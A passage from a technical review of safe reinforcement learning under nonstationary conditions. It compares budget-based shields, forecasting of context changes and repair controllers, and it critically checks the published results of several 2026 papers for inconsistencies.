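The weight μ plays the same role as λ, but it doesn't accumulate past excesses. It can jump as soon as the predictions change, and comfortable days don't allow the supervisor to exceed the budget later. The delay in learning the predictions remains.

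That delay can be long. The average discomfort exceeded the budget while the supervisor was learning how much discomfort each schedule causes. It then settled at the budget after about 600 rounds for b = 30, about 1,500 for b = 20, and longer still for a tight budget of 2. A round is a day, so 1,500 rounds are about four years. These figures probably overstate how long the supervisor kept choosing badly, because they come from an average over all rounds so far, which falls slowly.

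Pandit and colleagues compared their method with two others that set the weight from accumulated excesses. In a second benchmark, the supervisor picks one of six controllers for a simulated drone and must limit how far the drone rises above its target height. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. The others took about 10,000, and more than half of their total violation occurred during that time. Afterwards, their weights varied about three times as much as the new method's, and they exceeded the budget about four times as often on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

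They also prove that the total excess, without subtracting anything for rounds under budget, grows at most about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. The average excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but the theorem doesn't limit how long any one violation lasts. The theorem assumes that each controller's expected cost under given conditions stays the same, which was true in both benchmarks.

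The method needs a sufficiently high upper limit on μ, which can be set using a safe fallback controller with a known margin below the budget. In the building with a budget of 10, the best policy needed a weight μ of 0.31. When Pandit and colleagues capped μ at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run, however much the supervisor learned about its schedules.

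## Recovery when conditions keep changing

During training, CSPO took about 84 episodes to bring the Car robot's cost back within its limit. If the floor changed every 50 episodes, a robot that recovered at that speed might never comply, because the floor would change again before it recovered. Several methods from 2026 are designed to prevent this by tightening a safety limit around a change instead of waiting for the policy to learn. The evidence for them comes from simulated driving and image classifiers, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

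### How violations join up

Suppose every change of floor pushes the robot's cost above the threshold, a monitor needs 5 episodes to detect the change, and the correction takes another 15. If the floor changes every 30 episodes, the robot violates the constraint for 20 of them and complies for 10. If the floor changes every 15 episodes and each change undoes the correction so far, the robot never complies.

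Changes at random times can interrupt a recovery even when the average interval is long enough. Let p be the chance of a change in each episode and n the number of episodes a recovery takes. A recovery finishes before the next change with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average violation lasts

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

episodes. For a recovery that takes 20 episodes, this gives:

| Average interval between changes | Recoveries that finish before the next change | Average length of a violation |
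|---|---|---|
| 60 episodes | 71% | 24 episodes |
| 30 episodes | 51% | 29 episodes |
| 10 episodes | 12% | 72 episodes |
| 5 episodes | 1% | 429 episodes |

Faster recovery helps most when changes are frequent. When conditions change every 10 episodes on average, cutting recovery time from 20 episodes to 10 shortens the average violation from 72 episodes to 19.

Benchmarks often avoid the problem by leaving long intervals between changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces one in which the HalfCheetah robot loses or regains a leg every million steps. The learning algorithm also receives a signal when each change happens, which removes the detection delay. CSPO's time to safety on the undamaged HalfCheetah was about 164,000 steps, so a million steps is probably enough to recover. Even so, existing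 methods generally failed to both stay safe and retain what they had learned under earlier conditions. A policy that loses what it learned has to recover again whenever those conditions return.

Theoretical guarantees also require some limit on change. *Bandits in Flux* (2026), which studies repeated choices among options whose costs vary, notes that worst-case bounds against the best choice in each round are impossible without further assumptions. One of its measures of change takes the largest change in any option's cost from each round to the next and adds these up. For example, if only a detour's cost changes, a single rise from 10 to 30 gives a total of 20, while switching between those values 100 times gives 2,000.

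### Comparing the coming change with past recoveries

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to check in advance whether a change is too large for the system to handle. The method works as follows:

1. A network summarizes recent driving as a list of numbers, κ, called the context. It reflects conditions such as traffic density and how aggressively other cars drive.
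2. Another network forecasts the context κ′ ten updates ahead.
3. The distance between the two, A = ‖κ′ − κ‖, is the predicted size of the change.
4. The system compares A with its capacity C, which is roughly the largest change from which it has recovered before.

The capacity comes from training records:

C = the q-quantile of all A after which the average violation rate stayed at or below η

The average covers the 1,000 steps after the change, η is the tolerated rate, and q is high, so that C lies near the top of the recorded values. The ratio is

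ρ = A/(C + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ρ is above 1, the system lowers the highest predicted cost it allows for an action from its normal value L₀ to

L₀ − s·max(0, ρ − 1)

where s sets the strength of the response. Suppose C is 0.5 and the forecast change is 0.8, so ρ is 1.6. With L₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the limit drops to 0.18. A shield then replaces any action above the limit with the lowest-risk one that passes, or with a cautious fallback if none does. The same ratio can also add a penalty on risky actions to the reward from which the policy learns.

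The capacity formula leaves out failed recoveries, which can make C too high. Suppose a system recovered from 90 of 100 changes of size 0.3 but only 10 of 40 changes of size 0.8. The 95 percent quantile of the successes is 0.8, so the method would treat another change of that size as manageable, even though the system failed to recover from three out of four of them. The formula also counts changes that never caused a violation as recoveries. Distance is the same in both directions, so a forecast of thinner traffic tightens the limit as much as a forecast of denser traffic.

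### Why the driving test can't show recovery

Tomashevskiy tested the method in a simulator where a car merges onto a highway. Four versions of the same learning algorithm each trained for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps in violation, in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps of the run | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
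|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The combined version had the lowest violation rate soon after a change, and the shield alone had the lowest rates on the other two measures. But the rows for the penalty alone and the shield alone are impossible under the stated definitions, because the average rate over the 1,000-step windows after changes is higher than the rate in the worst 1,000-step window of the run. Tomashevskiy must have computed at least one of the measures differently from how he describes it.

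The bigger problem is how often conditions changed. At each step, traffic had a 0.5 chance of switching to another condition, so a condition lasted two steps on average. Each run had about 10,000 switches, and the 1,000 steps after any one of them contained about 500 more. These windows overlap so much that their average violation rate is close to the rate over the whole run. The same is true of the later windows, which explains why the version without a safety mechanism has nearly the same rate in both sets (6.9 and 7.0 percent).

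When the later rate is lower, as with the shield, the difference may not reflect recovery, because only the early windows include the first 3,000 steps, when the policy has had the least training.

Forecasting is also nearly useless at this switching rate. If the context updates at every step, a condition has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting through all ten updates in the forecast. The car effectively trained in one stable mixture of traffic conditions. The results suggest that the safety mechanisms reduce violations in such a mixture, but not that they speed up recovery.

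Tomashevskiy also tried slower switching and found lower violation rates than the baseline at every setting. Even at the slowest setting, a condition lasted only 100 steps on average, so conditions changed about ten times in each 1,000-step window. A test of recovery could instead hold each condition for 5,000 steps and train for much longer than 20,000 steps, because a 20,000-step run would include only three changes. It should also report task performance, which Tomashevskiy did not.

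Tomashevskiy's follow-up, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes conditions between episodes but not within them. The system forecasts the contexts of coming episodes and uses past forecast errors to set a region of plausible contexts around each forecast. It then looks for actions that keep enough distance from other cars in every context in that region. The method substantially reduced collisions, including when conditions changed at rates not seen in training.

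This set-up suits forecasting better, since a whole episode follows each change. But forecasting relies on a pattern in the sequence of conditions. Past forecast errors give little protection against a change unlike any before it.

### Turning the remaining budget into a limit on each action

A system can also respond to the cost it has already incurred, without forecasting anything. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes such a method, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, or CPSS. It spreads the remaining budget B evenly over the N steps left in the episode:

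limit on the next action's cost = g·B/N

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or when traffic density departs from a recent average, so a sudden change tightens the limit immediately. The shield replaces any action from the policy whose predicted cost is above the limit.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 20 for 100 steps, and g is 1. The limit starts at 0.2 per step. In the first 20 steps, the car runs into traffic that the shield underestimates and incurs a cost of 12. That leaves 8 units for 80 steps, so the limit falls to 0.1. If the car then incurs only 0.05 per step for 40 steps, it has 6 units left for the last 40, and the limit rises to 0.15.

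The early overuse of the budget could happen only if a prediction was wrong or no safe action was available. An action at the limit uses its fair share of the budget and leaves the limit unchanged, while an action below the limit raises it. With perfect predictions and a safe action always available, the budget part of the limit would therefore never tighten. The total could not exceed the budget either, because no single action may use more than what remains.

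But unused budget accumulates. If the car incurs no cost for 99 steps, it may incur all 20 units on the last one. The rule also works badly for costs that are either 0 or 1. The Car robot's budget of 25 for 1,000 steps gives a starting limit of 0.025 per step, so if the episode has had no cost so far, the shield would block every step into a hazard until the last 25 steps. CPSS makes more sense for graded costs, such as closeness to another car.

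Tomashevskiy ran the same trained policy with and without CPSS on four driving tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Averaged over all tasks and conditions, the collision rate fell from 8.2 to 0.7 percent. The benefit varied with how much conditions changed:

| Degree of change | All tasks, no shield | All tasks, CPSS | Merging, no shield | Merging, CPSS |
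|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% | 12.3% | 0.84% |
| Average | 9.8% | 1.26% | 19.9% | 1.91% |
| High | 8.2% | 1.00% | 2.5% | 1.98% |

With CPSS, collisions were about seven times as common under the strongest changes as under constant conditions. In merging, the shield helped little under the strongest changes, mainly because the unshielded policy's collision rate had dropped to 2.5 percent.

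That drop may be an error. The unshielded collision rates for merging under mild, average and high change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances to other cars are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. Apart from the position of the decimal point, these numbers are nearly identical. Most of the standard deviations are also the same for collision rates, near-collisions and distances, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Some figures probably ended up in the wrong table, so the 91.6 percent reduction that Tomashevskiy reports needs to be replicated.

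CPSS comes with a bound on lost task performance but no measured rewards. If the shield intervenes with probability at most η at each step, and each replacement changes that step's reward by at most Δ, the discounted total changes by at most

ηΔ/(1 − γ)

With η = 0.05, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1. The proof includes only the change in reward at the moment of intervention. A car that brakes for one step may miss a gap in traffic and lose much more reward later, and the bound covers that later loss only if Δ includes it.

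### Adding forecasts to the budget

LILAC+, from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), combines the budget rule with the adjustment-speed ratio ρ. Its limit on an action's cost is

(B/N) / (1 + aR + b·max(0, ρ − 1))

where R is the predicted risk from traffic density, aggressive drivers and sensor noise, and a and b are weights. In the example above, the budget rule gave a limit of 0.1 after the early overspending. If R is 0.5, ρ is 1.6 and both weights are 1, the limit drops further, to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048. Each action also has to satisfy requirements on distance and closing speed that become stricter when the forecast is worse.

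Capacity here is the largest recent change after which the safety layer returned to acceptable actions without using its fallback. A single lucky recovery can therefore raise it. If no such recovery has occurred, the system uses a cautious default.

On the merging task under strong changes, Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained policy and with one that had fixed safety rules, using 30 runs from ten seeds:

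| Method | Steps in violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed safety rules | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed rules removed 97 percent of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8 percent, leaving it 38 percent below that of the unconstrained policy. That loss is large, but it may be a good trade if a violation could mean a crash.

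With a mean of 1.55 steps in violation, the longest violation also lasted at most 1.55 steps on average. The remaining violations were short, but it is unclear from the count whether LILAC+ ended them or they ended by themselves.

Detecting changes was easier in the test than it would be on the road, because LILAC+ read the current traffic settings directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors and would respond later. This delay matters most when changes are frequent, because it takes up a larger share of the time between changes.

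### Choosing a repair when labels and time are limited

A deployed system may have several possible repairs, some of them slow or expensive. The image classifiers of Lamaakal and colleagues, whose recovery-time definition came up earlier, use a controller that chooses among them. Monitors that need no labels estimate whether the inputs have changed (for example, a new scanner), the correct answers have changed, or only one subgroup is affected. The controller then looks up how much each repair would help. The table gives its price list and the expected reduction in the error rate after 150 steps, in percentage points:

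| Intervention | Cost | Waiting period | Reduction if inputs changed | Reduction if correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate confidence | 0.2 | None | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Adapt to recent unlabeled inputs | 1.0 | None | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | None | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Hand cases to a human | 0.3 | None | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Restore an earlier version | 1.5 | 400 steps | 4.0 | 6.0 |
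| Retrain | 12.0 | 800 steps | 8.5 | 10.5 |

If there is a 70 percent chance that the inputs have changed and a 30 percent chance that the correct answers have, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 5.8 points for adapting and 4.0 points for requesting labels. The controller weighs these benefits against the drawbacks only while its upper bound on the error rate is at or below 0.20. If the bound is higher, the controller immediately hands cases to a human and schedules a restore, or retraining if the last restore was too recent.

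The waiting periods limit how many changes the controller can repair. Suppose each change needs a restore or retraining, and changes arrive every 300 steps. The controller restores at step 0, retrains at step 300 and restores again at step 600. At step 900 neither repair is available, so humans must take over cases until step 1,000. In the long run, the controller can make at most three repairs per 800 steps, or about one every 267 steps, and it can't clear the backlog if changes arrive faster than that.

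Recovery is also limited by the supply of labels. The controller may request 3,000 in total, and each arrives 50 steps late. If a repair has brought the true error rate down to 10 percent, the formula of Lamaakal and colleagues requires about 850 labels to show that the rate is below 20 percent, so 3,000 labels are enough for only three such confirmations. The published rules allow at most 64 labels per check, but the system would fail the test even with 100 labels and no errors. No confirmation is possible under these rules, so the experiments must have used some other rule.

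Lamaakal and colleagues report these recovery times, in steps:

| Method | Hospital images | Drawings and photographs | Artificially altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 210 | 260 | 185 |
| Hand over uncertain cases only | 160 | 205 | 148 |
| Controller without the error bound | 98 | 141 | 84 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 96 | 132 | 92 |
| Adapt at every step | 74 | 110 | 66 |
| Full controller | 62 | 88 | 58 |

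The full controller recovers fastest on all three, and the error bound accounts for much of its lead. These recovery times conflict with both the counts of steps in violation and the reported costs. Adapting at every step should cost 1 unit per step, so its total cost on the hospital images should be at least 74, its recovery time in steps, but the reported total is 58.

Longer label delays slowed recovery on the hospital images, but by less than the delay itself. Recovery took 54 steps without a delay, 62 with a delay of 50 steps and 78 with a delay of 100. If the controller had to wait for new labels before it could recover, a 50-step delay should add about 50 steps, not 8. Handing over difficult cases probably accounts for much of the early recovery, because it immediately lowers the error rate on the remaining cases.

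Raising the label budget from 1,000 to 5,000 shortened recovery from 86 steps to 55. This is also hard to explain, because the controller's total cost in each test was less than the cost of 600 labels, so neither budget should have limited it.

The closest test of repeated change used images with artificial distortion that came and went in a regular cycle. Recovery took 61 steps with a short cycle and 60 with a long one, compared with 58 after a single sudden change. These results would be encouraging if the cycles were shorter than the waiting periods, but Lamaakal and colleagues don't give the cycle lengths. If each cycle lasted thousands of steps, every recovery would have finished long before the next change, and the test would provide little evidence about violations that join up because conditions change again before recovery.
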